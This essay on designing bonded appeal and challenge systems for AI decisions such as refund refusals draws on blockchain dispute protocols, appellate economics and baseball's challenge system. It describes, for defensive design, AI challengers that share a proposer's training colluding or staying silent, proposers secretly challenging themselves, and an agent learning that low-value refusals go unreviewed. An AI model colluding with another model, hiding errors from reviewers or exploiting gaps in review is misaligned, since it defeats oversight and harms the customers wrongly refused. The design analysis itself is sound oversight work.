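*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok labelled 91 percent of its moderation decisions as fully automated. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service. It received 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 6 percent of those actions, though the two counts may not cover the same decisions.

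TikTok's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with these complaints. TikTok puts the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6 percent, meaning that 2.4 percent of the items it acted on had broken no rule. Over 258.7 million actions, that would be about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet complaints led to about 7.1 million full or partial reversals, which exceeds that total even before counting mistakes that nobody disputed. Part of the gap may come from mismatched counts, but a ladder's designer shouldn't accept the error rate a proposer reports for itself without an independent check.

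For other platforms, even the extent of automation is unclear. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described heavy automation in their summary reports but labelled none of their individual decisions fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it made them almost instantly.

### The verifier's dilemma

Patients and users challenge decisions because they have lost something, but checking by strangers or rival models depends on a reward, which disappears as the system improves and there are fewer errors to find. Loi Luu and colleagues described this problem for blockchains in 2015 and named it the *verifier's dilemma*.

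Suppose a firm can check a refund decision for $0.20 and earns $5 for each mistake it proves. When 5 percent of decisions are wrong, the average check earns $0.25, so the firm makes a small profit. The shop then improves its agent until only 1 percent are wrong. The average check now earns $0.05, which is $0.15 less than it costs, so the firm stops checking and nobody is left to notice if the agent gets worse again.

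In general, checking pays only if

e × R > c,

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, R the reward and c the cost of a check. Here the break-even error rate is c/R, or 4 percent. A shop that wanted to cheat its customers could wrongly refuse 3 percent of refunds on purpose, and it would still not pay the firm to look. A reward of $50 would lower the threshold to 0.4 percent, but no finite reward removes it.

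*Seeded errors* are wrong decisions planted on purpose, so that the firm has something to find even when the agent makes no mistakes. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner call them *forced errors* in Truebit, a protocol for outsourced computation they published in 2017. At random times, the party doing a calculation must submit a wrong answer, without penalty, and anyone who catches it wins a jackpot.

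If the shop plants errors in 1 percent of files and pays $30 for each one caught, a checker earns an average of $0.30 per file from planted errors alone. At 10,000 decisions a week, the shop plants 100 errors and pays $3,000 in prizes, while checking costs $2,000. The prizes must at least cover the cost of checking, so if three firms each check every file and share the prizes, the prizes must total at least $6,000.

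Truebit's designers also had to stop challengers from collecting several shares through several accounts. When k accounts catch the same forced error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2 to the power k − 1. Two accounts each get half the jackpot, so a challenger earns no more with two accounts than with one. With three accounts, the total falls to three-quarters of the jackpot.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or challengers will learn to find only the planted kind. The shop must also keep each planted refusal from reaching the customer, and whoever knows where the errors are must not tell a challenger. In Truebit the proposer knows when its error is forced, so it could tell a friend.

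A retainer, a fixed fee for being available, keeps specialist challengers in business through long periods when there are no mistakes to find, but on its own it pays them even if they check nothing. The shop can instead pay the challenger firm, say, $2,500 a week on condition that it catches at least nine in ten planted errors. This gives the firm a steadier income than prizes would, and the catch rate measures how well it is checking.

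Subsidies suit the people affected by a decision, who already have a motive to challenge it but may lack the money or skill. Besides waiving the bond for customers who can't afford it, the shop could pay for an assistant that reads their refusals. Repaying challengers' expenses is riskier. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, point out that repayment requires proof of the expenses or a cap on them, because challengers could inflate their bills or split one claim across several accounts.

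### A proposer that challenges itself

Paying challengers out of the proposer's bond creates another problem, which Lee (2025) analysed for optimistic rollups in *Hollow Victory*. A proposer submits a false result. If nobody notices, the fraud succeeds. If an honest challenger disputes it, the proposer opens a second dispute through an account it secretly controls and makes sure that dispute finishes first, so that this account collects the reward instead of the honest challenger.

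Let D be the bond and α the share of it that goes to the winning challenger. The proposer's loss is only

(1 − α) × D.

With a $1,000 bond and a 90 percent reward, a proposer who wins the challenge against their own false result loses only $100. The ladder still corrects the result, but the honest challenger has spent money without earning the reward and may not challenge next time, while the proposer can afford to try again. Lee reports that most rollups guarantee the winner nearly all of the bond, which makes this tactic almost free. Arbitrum guarantees only 1 percent, though its governing body can award more.

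A proposer without a second account can auction off the right to win the dispute. Lee assumes that the challengers value the prize almost equally, within a spread of μ, and that the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. With n bidders, the proposer's expected loss is (1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1). More bidders therefore reduce the loss from cheating. If μ is $50, the proposer loses $120 with four bidders and $111 with eight. This effect is limited because Lee's condition for joining is μ > c(n + 1), where c is the cost of taking part. If c is $5, the auction attracts at most eight bidders.

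Lee proposes two defences. The first is to hold the reward in escrow until every dispute over the same decision has finished, so that finishing first brings no advantage. The second is a *commit-reveal* scheme, in which challengers submit their choices in scrambled form and disclose them later, so that the proposer can't wait for an honest challenge before making its own from a second account. But the proposer could still commit a challenge from that account as a precaution and disclose it only if somebody else discloses one. The scheme therefore also needs a penalty for committing a challenge and not disclosing it.

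Proposers can also pay challengers to stay silent. In Shavell's model, settlements between litigants don't weaken the threat of appeal, because the litigants settle for a sum within the range that neither would have appealed. That reasoning assumes that the challenger suffered the loss. A stranger looking for rewards has no loss to recover and will accept any payment larger than the expected reward, and the customer never learns that someone found the mistake.

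### One winner or many

Lee and colleagues asked in December 2025 whether any reward rule can meet two goals in the worst case. An honest challenger who disputes a fraudulent proposal should expect at least to break even, and the proposer and its secret partners should together lose at least a fraction η of the bond. In the model, the proposer colludes with A of the N challengers, where A is less than half of N. The protocol pays out a share α of the bond and destroys the rest.

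On average, the partners recover A/N of the payout, so the group loses D × (1 − αA/N). To meet the second goal, α must therefore be at most (1 − η)N/A. The first goal sets a minimum payout, which depends on who wins the reward.

Suppose the first valid challenger takes the whole reward, and challengers can pay to go first, as they can on many blockchains. If the proposer sells the places in the queue, a challenger working with the proposer can outbid everyone, because the money stays within their group. An honest challenger then never wins and loses what it spent finding the error. If an outsider sells the places, competing challengers bid away nearly the whole reward, and the winner can't recover what it spent finding the error. A larger reward doesn't fix this, because the bids rise with it.

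These impossibility results assume that someone completely controls the queue. Lee and colleagues note that real challenge periods usually span many blocks of transactions, which gives honest challengers more chances. But a similar danger exists outside blockchains. If the shop runs its own complaints portal and rewards the first valid complaint, it decides whose complaint counts as first.

Under fair ordering, chance decides between challengers who arrive together. Each pays c₁ to find the error, and the winner also pays c₂ to carry the dispute through. A challenger breaks even when (αD − c₂)/N − c₁ is at least zero, which means

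αD ≥ Nc₁ + c₂.

With a payout of $900, a finding cost of $10 and a dispute cost of $50, the system can support 85 challengers. If one more joins, every challenger can expect to lose money.

The alternative is to divide the reward equally among all valid challengers, which makes a place at the front of the queue nearly worthless. Every challenger now pays both costs, c = c₁ + c₂, and receives αD/N. Both goals hold if

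Nc/D ≤ α ≤ min(1, (1 − η)N/A).

From this, Lee and colleagues derive what they call a scale-free condition: a bond of at least Ac/(1 − η) is enough for any number of challengers, so it would depend only on how many collude. But α can't exceed 1, so the left-hand side also requires the bond D to be at least Nc, which grows with every honest challenger. They concede that the scale-free result holds only while A/N is greater than 1 − η, but in that range Ac/(1 − η) is already larger than Nc.

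Take 10 colluders, η = 0.8 and the same costs as before. The minimum bonds are:

| Challengers | Reward shared by all | One winner, fair ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3,000 | about $583 |
| 50 | $3,000 | $550 |
| 100 | $6,000 | $1,050 |
| 200 | $12,000 | $2,050 |

Sharing the reward among challengers requires a larger bond, however many challengers there are, because all of them have to carry the dispute through. Its main advantage is that controlling the queue no longer matters. But it also gives people a reason to enter under several names. Whenever a share covers the cost of a challenge, an extra account loses nothing, so the proposer can keep adding accounts until its side holds a majority, which the model assumes it does not have.

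The operator of an AI ladder can avoid much of this by registering a few challengers and checking who owns them. Five challengers with costs of $60 each need a total payout of only $300. The operator should pay every challenger that submits a valid challenge within the window, and withhold part of the bond so that a proposer secretly working with a challenger still loses money.

### Challengers that share the proposer's training

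AI challengers can let wrong decisions stand, as colluders would, simply because they make the same mistakes as the model that decided. If the shop uses one model to decide refunds and a copy of it to dispute them, and the first counts the days from the wrong date, the copy is likely to do the same. Partly shared training can matter too. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges favoured answers from models that resembled them.

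Related models can also influence each other in ways that people can't see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the same preference, though the numbers had no visible connection to owls. This generally happened only when both models started from the same base model. An overseer who reads everything that passes between a proposer and a related challenger could therefore miss what one picks up from the other. Both experiments show how related models can fail together, but neither involved bonds or deliberate collusion, so they don't show how often such models would conspire.

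When applying the reward rules, a designer should count challengers by origin. Lee and colleagues treat people who pool their money for a stake as one challenger, and it makes sense to treat several copies of one model the same way. If three of five challengers are copies of the proposer, the colluding side may already have a majority.

Withholding part of the bond can backfire when every challenger is a copy of the proposer. Suppose a developer trains the proposer and the challenger to maximise their combined reward. When the challenger exposes a mistake, the proposer loses 10 points and the challenger gains 4, so together they lose 6. If the challenger stays silent, they lose nothing. The withheld part deters fraud only if an outsider might expose it, so at least one challenger should be a person or a model from another developer, rewarded separately from the proposer.

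Seeded errors can reveal when a challenger fails to object, if the designer chooses them well. A challenger that is a copy of the proposer may easily catch an invented mistake that the proposer would never make, yet miss the proposer's usual ones. The seeded errors should therefore include real mistakes by the proposer, taken from earlier reversals and random audits.

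## Setting the bond

The size of the bond determines how sure a challenger has to be before objecting. Reviewers spend their time on weak complaints if the bond is too small, and people with good complaints stay silent if it is too large.

### How sure a challenger has to be

Suppose a challenger expects the reviewer to reverse a decision with probability q. A reversal is worth V to her, and the ladder pays her a reward R on top. Challenging costs her c in time and effort whether she wins or loses, and she forfeits the bond B only if she loses. On average, a challenge earns her

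q(V + R) − (1 − q)B − c,

which is positive when

q > (B + c) / (V + R + B).

The right-hand side is her threshold. If V + R is $100 and c is $10, she challenges whenever her chance of winning is above 10 percent without a bond, or above 40 percent with a $50 bond.

A designer who wants a particular threshold t can solve for the bond:

B = (t(V + R) − c) / (1 − t).

For t = 0.4 this gives (40 − 10) / 0.6, or $50. A threshold of 0.9, which demands near-certainty, raises the bond to $800. If the result is negative, complaining already costs so much that it deters cases the designer wants to hear, so she should make complaining easier instead of requiring a bond.

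The suitcase customer's $10 bond looks weak by this measure. If her refund is worth $180, the reward is $5 and complaining takes $5 worth of her time, the threshold is 15/195, or about 8 percent. A customer whom the shop fairly refused would still complain if she had a 10 percent chance of winning. Raising the threshold to 40 percent would require a $115 bond.

### What the threshold should be

Challengers weigh only their own costs. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, gives an example in which a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000 and the opponent and the court pay $30,000 each. On average, the appellant gains from appealing when the chance of success is above 16 percent (40/250), but society gains only when it is above 40 percent (100/250).

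Shavell's remedy is to charge the appellant a fee equal to the opponent's and the court's costs. In this example the fee is $60,000, so the appellant bears the full $100,000 cost and the threshold rises to 40 percent. Actual fees were far lower; filing an appeal in a US federal court cost $450 at the time.

On an AI ladder, the right threshold is likewise the total cost of a review divided by the value of a correction. That value can differ greatly from the sum in dispute. A $180 refund only moves money from the shop to the customer, so correcting one refusal may be worth much less than $180 to society. But if the reversal reveals that the agent always counts from the shipping date, it could prevent hundreds of wrong refusals. Shavell suggests paying appellants the difference when a reversal is worth more to society than to them, and taxing them when it is worth less, though he doubts that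 courts could measure the difference. A shop can estimate it more easily by searching its records for other decisions with the same mistake, and can set the reward accordingly. A larger reward lowers the challenger's threshold, so the shop has to recalculate the bond.

### Fees compared with bonds

A challenger pays a fee whether she wins or loses, but forfeits a bond only if she loses. In Shavell's example, the bond that produces a 40 percent threshold is (0.4 × 250,000 − 40,000) / 0.6, or $100,000. At exactly 40 percent, the appellant expects to forfeit 60 percent of $100,000, the same $60,000 as the fee. At other odds the two differ:

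| Chance of winning | Expected gain, no charge | With a $60,000 fee | With a $100,000 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$15,000 | −$75,000 | −$105,000 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $185,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |

The bond takes much more from people with weak cases than from people with strong ones, who lose little. It also gives challengers more reason to look for clear mistakes, since they keep most of the gain from finding one.

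The bond's advantage over the fee shrinks for a challenger who can't afford to lose. Including her own $40,000 in costs, she needs $100,000 to appeal under the fee but $140,000 under the bond. If she has $120,000 in savings, she can pay the fee but can't post the bond, however strong her case.

The risk may deter even a challenger who can raise the money. Suppose she has $200,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics under which losing half of one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. Under the fee, she would appeal if her chance of success were above 55 percent, but under the bond it would have to be above 63 percent. She would prefer the bond to the fee only if her chance were above about 76 percent.

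A designer could therefore let challengers choose between the two. Challengers who are indifferent to risk still need a 40 percent chance of winning to make an appeal worthwhile under either option, so having the choice doesn't lead them to bring more weak cases. Cautious challengers can use whichever option suits their case.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The challenger's q is the chance that the reviewer will reverse the decision, which is not the same as the chance that the decision is wrong. Let a be the probability that the reviewer reverses a wrong decision and b the probability that the reviewer reverses a correct one. A challenger who believes the decision is wrong with probability p has

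q = pa + (1 − p)b.

The value of q is a if she is certain the decision was a mistake and b if she is certain it was correct. The bond can separate these two kinds of appellant only if it puts the threshold between b and a.

In the earlier case, winning is worth $100 and challenging costs $10. If the reviewer reverses 90 percent of wrong decisions and 10 percent of correct ones, any bond up to $800 deters challenges to correct decisions but not to wrong ones. If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, the bond has to be between about $29 and $200. With a smaller bond, people can profit on average from challenging decisions they know are correct, and with a larger one, even someone certain that a decision is wrong loses money on average by challenging it. If the reviewer reverses correct and wrong decisions equally often, no bond can deter challenges to correct decisions without also deterring challenges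 to wrong ones.

If a designer sees many bad challenges, a weak reviewer may therefore be the cause. Raising the bond would deter some of these challenges, but the weaker reviewer already rules against honest challengers three times in ten, and they would lose more money each time.

### Money that depends on the outcome elsewhere

V has to include everything the challenger gains from a reversal, including gains outside the case. In the suitcase dispute, the shop posted $50 to contest the ruling about the broken wheel. If that ruling would also settle 400 similar claims of $180 each, winning is worth $72,000 to the shop. With $10 in costs, its threshold is below 0.1 percent, so it would challenge almost any ruling against it. Raising the threshold to 40 percent would require a bond of about $48,000.

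A proposer can profit from a wrong decision too, and its bond then works like the penalty in a random audit. If the proposer gains $72,000 when a wrong decision stands, the bond has to exceed $18,000 to make proposing one unprofitable if challengers catch 80 percent of such decisions, and $72,000 if they catch half.

The blockchain betting platform Augur applies this comparison to the whole system. Holders of its token, REP, decide how bets turned out, and as a last resort they commit their tokens to an outcome. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), in *Augur*, require that an attacker lose more in tokens than the attack could win in bets. They assume that tokens committed to a false outcome become worthless and that at least half of all tokens go to the true one, so an attacker has to give up tokens worth half of the total. They also allow for bets outside Augur that pay out according to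 its results, up to half the value of the bets on Augur. The attacker could then win one and a half times the value of the bets on Augur, so all the tokens together have to be worth at least three times the value of those bets. Augur aims for five times, as a margin of safety.

But nobody can measure the outside bets, and Peterson and colleagues concede that this leaves Augur's security uncertain. The designer of an AI appeal ladder also can't see everything a challenger stands to gain. She can limit the hidden gain by not letting one ruling automatically decide hundreds of other cases, or she can raise the bond when a party keeps disputing.

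### Bonds that grow with each round

With rising bonds, the first objection can be cheap, and a party pays heavily only by persisting. In Augur, an initial reporter stakes REP on an outcome, which becomes final unless others dispute it. To replace it with another outcome, disputers must together stake

B = 2A − 3S,

where A is the total stake on all outcomes so far and S is the stake already on the outcome they favour. Once they fill the bond, their outcome has S + B = 2(A − S) behind it, exactly twice the stake on all the others combined.

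This ratio sets the winners' return at 40 percent of their stake. When an outcome becomes final, Augur destroys 20 percent of the losing stake and divides the rest among the winners. The winners staked twice as much as the losers, so they earn 0.8/2, or 40 percent. Peterson and colleagues prove that every successful disputer who backed the final outcome earns this return, unless a last-resort vote over a different bet interrupts the process. Augur's *Reporting & Disputing FAQ* gives the same figure but excludes stakes that users placed in advance and the dispute never used.

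If the initial stake is $10 and two camps keep disputing each other, the first four bonds are $20, $30, $60 and $120. Each later bond is double the one before, so the tenth is $7,680. A bond equal to 2.5 percent of all REP triggers the last-resort vote, which a dispute reaches after at most 20 rounds.

With a 40 percent return on the bond, a disputer who has no bet on the outcome has V = 0 and R = 0.4B, so her threshold is (B + c) / 1.4B. Even if disputing costs her nothing (c = 0), she has to be more than 71 percent sure of winning.

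Reality.eth, a system for answering questions on the Ethereum blockchain, uses a simpler rule. According to its *White paper*, anyone can post an answer with a bond, and each new answer needs a bond at least double the previous one. An answer becomes final if nobody posts another within a set time, but before then anyone can pay an arbitrator to decide.

The white paper gives an example in which a question has a reward of 100 and bonds rise from 1 to 64. Alice gives the correct answer with bonds of 1 and 4, and Bob disputes her with 2 and 8. Charlie takes over Alice's answer with 16, Dave disputes him with 32, and Charlie replies with 64. When the answer becomes final, Bob has lost 10 and Dave 32. Charlie gains 136, including the reward, and Alice gains 6, including 4 that Charlie pays her for taking over her answer. Reality.eth includes this payment because the person who first finds the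 right answer may be unable to afford the later bonds.

Doubling also raises the cost of settling a dispute. *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers a system that multiplies the stake by M each round, with costs proportional to the stake. It shows that the expected total cost stays finite only if the chance of settling in each round exceeds 1 − 1/M, which is one half for doubling. If parties dispute 40 percent of results at every round, the expected total is five times the cost of the first round. At 50 percent, the expected total grows without limit unless the ladder caps the number of rounds.

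According to Base's *bond incentives*, the rollup raises its bonds more slowly, by about 9.5 percent per level, to follow the computing cost of each move in a dispute. This suits a ladder where the bond mainly has to cover the cost of the next review. Augur and Reality.eth need steeper increases because they use bonds to measure how strongly each side believes its answer.

### Challengers who can't afford the bond

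Steep increases favour the side with more money, and so does any large bond or fee. Shavell acknowledges that significant fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to appeals. Efficiency is also a reason to charge poorer people less. The cautious appellant with $200,000 needed a 63 percent chance of success before she would risk a $100,000 bond, so she would not bring some good cases with lower odds. A bond of about $36,000 would lower her threshold to 40 percent, the level society wants.

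A full waiver would lower the threshold in the $100 example from 40 to 10 percent, so reviewers would also receive many cases not worth hearing. A reduced bond, or a few free challenges a year, would help the same people without attracting as many weak complaints.

Challengers can also pool their money. Augur lets any number of REP holders fill a bond together, and each of them earns the same 40 percent. When a bond passes 0.02 percent of all REP, the next round can't start until a new weekly window opens, which gives honest users time to raise the money. Arbitrum's dispute protocol needs pools because its bonds are so large. Its *BoLD FAQ* proposes bonds of 1,110 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to resolve a dispute fully.

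Pools can raise large sums when contributors care about the system as a whole. The developer Micah Zoltu collected 200,000 REP to push Augur into its last-resort procedure as a test (Omelchenko, *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*). A customer with one rejected refund would find it harder to persuade strangers to read her file, but a consumer group could pool its members' bonds.

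A commercial funder could instead post the bond in return for a share of the winnings. A funder with hundreds of cases can absorb single losses, so it doesn't share the customer's fear of risk, but it receives only part of the gain. If it pays the $50 bond and the $10 cost in return for half of the $100, it needs a chance of success above 60 percent to make a profit. It will therefore turn down cases with a 40 to 60 percent chance that reviewers ought to hear. It also has little reason to help someone who wants an account restored or an insulting label removed, because there is no money to share.

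### Staking the right to challenge

Everyone can post a bond that consists of future challenges rather than money. Major League Baseball introduced such a system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, catcher or pitcher can ask an automated camera system to check the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

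Players made 10,557 challenges during the regular season and won 54 percent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59 percent, batters 49 percent and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40 percent.

Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, worked out when a team should use a challenge. If a corrected call is worth G runs, and losing a challenge costs L runs in future corrections, a team should challenge when

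qG > (1 − q)L.

This is the challenger's rule with L in place of the bond and no other costs. L depends on how many challenges remain and how much of the game is left. For a correction worth 0.1 runs at the start of a game, a home team's batter needs a 47 percent chance of success to justify a challenge when the team has two left, and a 61 percent chance when it has one.

The value of the correction matters even more. In one game, Starling Marte didn't challenge a third strike that ended the first inning with two runners on base. Correcting it would have been worth 0.782 runs, enough to justify a challenge if he had more than a 10 percent chance of winning it. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch he faced with nobody on base. The correction was worth 0.032 runs, so he needed to be 73 percent sure. Lowe won his challenge, but under the model a batter should usually pass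 in his situation and challenge in Marte's.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 later games, keeping the recorded pitches fixed. The rule made 6.14 challenges per game and won 43.8 percent of them, while the players made 4.59 and won 54.7 percent. The rule still recovered 18.5 percent more value in runs. Players were too cautious on average, and their higher success rate came partly from that caution. A designer who sees challengers win nearly every time should consider whether the stake is too high.

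Challenge rights lose value as they approach expiry, so people use them on weaker cases. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, in roughly the first half of the season, teams with both challenges left won 60 percent of those they made in the first inning and 36 percent in the ninth. The drop is consistent with this effect, but expiry may not explain all of it, because the importance of individual calls also changes during a game. A shop that reset every customer's complaint quota on 1 January could expect a rush of weak complaints in December. Returning each lost challenge a fixed time after the loss would avoid a shared deadline.

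Quotas work less well when the reviewer is unreliable. A shop's second-tier reviewer has to interpret a policy, and can make mistakes that baseball's cameras avoid by measuring the pitch. Suppose a customer disputes only real mistakes. If the reviewer recognises 90 percent of them, the customer would win 18 times on average before losing two challenges. If the reviewer recognises 70 percent, the average falls to fewer than five wins.

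The stake also has no value to someone who expects never to need another challenge, such as the suitcase customer, who may never shop there again. Quotas therefore suit repeat users, such as a baseball team that faces hundreds of calls, a marketplace seller or a firm that runs AI challengers. A small money bond suits occasional users.

### What an AI model can lose

The challenger's rule assumes that losing the stake matters to whoever decides whether to challenge, which may not be true of an AI model. There seem to be no experiments comparing different stakes for models, so the case for each stake rests on how developers train and run their systems.

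Money is the weakest direct influence on a model, because the model doesn't own any. When the customer's assistant loses a $10 bond, the customer or the assistant's developer pays. This gives them a reason to retrain the model, change its instructions or replace it, which can improve later decisions. A model that follows instructions can also apply the threshold itself if its operator tells it the size of the bond, the reward and the costs.

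Reward in training acts on the model directly. If the developer subtracts points for failed challenges and adds them for successful ones, the model becomes less likely to bring the kind that fail, whether or not it wants points. The effect has to carry over to live use, however, because the model can't lose training reward once the developer stops updating it. The model also learns what the reviewer will accept, including the reviewer's mistakes, so the developer should base the penalties on the most reliable verdicts available, such as those of the human tier.

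Reputation could be a public record of how often a model's challenges succeed. Customers might use it to choose an assistant, and the second tier might use it to decide which disputes to read first. Like money, reputation mainly influences the company behind the model, which wants customers. The company can also escape a bad record by releasing the same model under a new name. And if the record shows only the success rate, a company can improve it by having its model challenge only obvious mistakes, as the cautious baseball teams did.

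Challenge rights have an advantage over the other stakes because they limit the harm from bad challenges even when they don't deter them. A model that keeps bringing bad challenges soon loses the right to bring any. A model that plans ahead has a reason to be careful whatever its goals, as long as future challenges would help it reach them. The equivalent stake for a proposer is the right to have its decisions stand unless disputed. After a set number of reversals, the shop could send all of the agent's refusals to the second tier until its record improves.

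A short-sighted model might still use up its challenges on trivial cases and have none left for a serious one, so an operator should reserve some for people to use. The quota also has to apply per operator, not per running copy of the model. Otherwise a company could start a thousand copies and receive two thousand challenges.

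## Choosing the tiers of review

Posting a bond sends a dispute to the next tier. In the refund example, that tier was a larger model, with a human arbitrator above it. Another shop might send every dispute straight to a person, or have three models review it first. Each extra tier takes money and time, so the designer should know what it adds.

### What a tier can add

A higher tier usually has to be more accurate than the one below, and it needs some independence from it. Shavell points out that if an appeals judge has the same preferences as the trial judge, nobody appeals, because the higher court would change nothing. Similarly, a second copy of the refund agent would probably also count the days from the shipping date. A higher tier can also add authority. The arbitrator may read a policy no better than the model does, but the shop can give her the power to decide what an ambiguous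 clause means.

A middle tier can also pay for itself by saving the time of the tier above. Suppose the second-tier model costs $1 per dispute and the arbitrator $20. If the model reads all 200 weekly disputes and 15 go on to the arbitrator, the total is $500, against $4,000 if she hears them all. In general, let m be the cost of the middle tier, h the cost of the human tier and r the share of disputes that continue upward. The middle tier saves money when

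m + rh < h, or r < 1 − m/h.

In this example, having the model review disputes first saves money unless more than 95 percent of them continue to the arbitrator. But if the model decides 10 percent of the 200 disputes wrongly, the arbitrator sees at most 15 of those 20 mistakes. The shop saves $3,500 a week and leaves at least five wrong rulings in place that she might have avoided.

### How far the first decision can stray

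In the basic appeal model, an appeal costs c, and nobody disputes a decision that is within c of the correct one. Shavell extends this to n levels of appeal. The top court wants the correct decision, d*, while each lower court has its own preference. An appeal to level i costs each side cᵢ.

The solution works down from the top. The court just below the top picks whatever it likes best between d* − cₙ and d* + cₙ, since anything outside that range would bring an appeal. The next court down can predict that choice and stay within cₙ₋₁ of it, and so on. The first decision therefore differs from d* by at most

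c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Whether the error gets that large depends on the middle tiers of review. Suppose the correct refund is $180 and the agent would prefer to pay nothing. A dispute before the second-tier model costs each side $20, and a further dispute before the arbitrator costs $50.

| What the second-tier model prefers | What it would award | Lowest award the agent can make without a dispute |
|---|---|---|
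| to save the shop money | $130 | $110 |
| the correct amount | $180 | $160 |
| to please customers | $230 | $210 |

If disputes went straight to the arbitrator at a cost of $50, the agent could award $130, which is $50 too little. Adding a neutral model as a tier before the arbitrator cuts the error to $20, but adding one that shares the agent's bias raises it to $70. With a model biased the other way, even an agent that favors low awards overpays by $30. The number of tiers therefore matters less than the cost of reaching each one and the direction of its bias. A model from the agent's own developer is cheap, but it may well share the agent's bias.

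Shavell concludes that choosing the top judges carefully can influence decisions at every tier below them with relatively few resources. As in the one-level model, this works only if lower judges can predict what higher judges would do.

Some unpredictability helps, though, when reviewers differ. Suppose one arbitrator would award $140 in the suitcase case and another $220. If the agent knows which of them would hear a dispute, it can stay close to that arbitrator's figure. If the shop picks the arbitrator at random after the dispute arrives, everyone has to plan for the average of $180. Shavell shows that, with random selection, reviewers who are right on average restrain the first decision just as well as reviewers who are always right.

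### A cheap look before a full review

A tier can also screen cases without deciding them. In 2010, Shavell studied a version of this called *discretionary review*, in which an appeals court takes a brief look at a case and decides whether to hear it. He uses the same example as for appeal fees, with a reversal worth $250,000 and a full appeal costing $100,000, and adds a preliminary look that costs $20,000. After the look, the court puts the chance that a full appeal would succeed at either 90 percent or 10 percent.

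An appellant who starts with a 50 percent chance of winning is equally likely to get good or bad news from the preliminary look, since half of 90 plus half of 10 is 50. After good news, a full appeal is worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000, or $125,000. After bad news, it would bring in an average of $25,000 and cost $100,000, so the appellant drops the case. The preliminary look is therefore worth 0.5 × $125,000 − $20,000, or $42,500. Going straight to a full appeal is worth 0.5 × $250,000 − $100,000, or $25,000. The preliminary look is worth $17,500 more because half the time it saves the cost of a full appeal.

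The same calculation gives different answers at other odds:

| Initial chance of reversal | Full appeal at once | Preliminary look first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | stop |
| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 | look first |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | look first |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | full appeal |

A case below 23 percent should end, one between 23 and 69 percent should get a preliminary look, and one above 69 percent should go straight to a full appeal. Without the preliminary look, only cases above 40 percent would be worth hearing, so the look also gives a chance to cases between 23 and 40 percent, which a court with no screening stage should turn away.

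AI makes the look much cheaper. If it cost $1,000 instead of $20,000, the range in which it is worthwhile would widen to between 11 and 89 percent, which covers most disputes. The look still has to be informative. If good news meant only a 70 percent chance and bad news 30 percent, starting with a $20,000 look in a 50 percent case would be worth $17,500, less than going straight to a full appeal.

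Shavell found no legal system that lets appellants choose between the two routes. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and he suspects that many of those appellants would have chosen the cheaper route. An AI ladder could easily offer the choice, but challengers won't always choose well. A challenger who pays only part of the cost of a full review saves less by learning that her case is weak, so she may skip a preliminary look that would have been worthwhile. In Shavell's model, a case rejected at the preliminary look can't go on to full review, so a shop that copies this rule makes its screening model's rejections final.

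### When the upper tier can refuse cases

The power to refuse cases also weakens the threat of a challenge. Shavell gives an example in which the correct decision is 10 and the adjudicator would prefer 2. An appeal costs each side 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, and the adjudicator doesn't know which. If the court must hear every appeal, the adjudicator chooses 8, and litigants appeal only if their cost is 1.

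Now suppose the court refuses any case where the correction is worth less to society than the two sides would spend. Correcting an 8 is worth 4/3 and costs 2, so the court would refuse. The adjudicator can now go down to 6.54, just short of the point where the court would start hearing litigants whose cost is 2. The total loss to society, counting both errors and appeal costs, rises from 1.4 to 3.8. (Shavell's appendix prints 24.95 for the second figure, but that is the adjudicator's own loss.)

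Each refusal makes sense by itself because the court weighs the cost and benefit of that one case, but not the effect of its refusals on later decisions. Refusing can still be right when errors do little harm. In a second example, the court refuses every appeal and the decision falls from 8 to 2, yet society gains because it saves the cost of the appeals.

A refund agent could learn the same lesson from its training data if the second tier never reads disputes under $15, because no refusal below that amount would ever count against the agent, however wrong. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* also lets its upper tiers decline a case, by rejecting the escalation and sending it back with comments. To keep the savings, a designer could fully review a random share of the disputes rejected at the preliminary look. The agent then can't count on its refusals going unreviewed, and the shop learns how often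 the preliminary look is wrong.

### Lower tiers that relax

So far the higher tier has restrained the lower one. It can also make the lower one careless, as Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, argue. Their trial judge dislikes two things: the harm from a wrong final verdict, which costs her αh, and the embarrassment of a reversal, which costs her z. Without appeals, a mistake costs her αh. If an appeals court corrects mistakes with probability q, a mistake costs her

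(1 − q)αh + qz.

This is lower than αh whenever αh is greater than z. A judge who cares more about the outcome than about her reputation therefore has less reason to be careful, because someone else will probably correct her mistakes.

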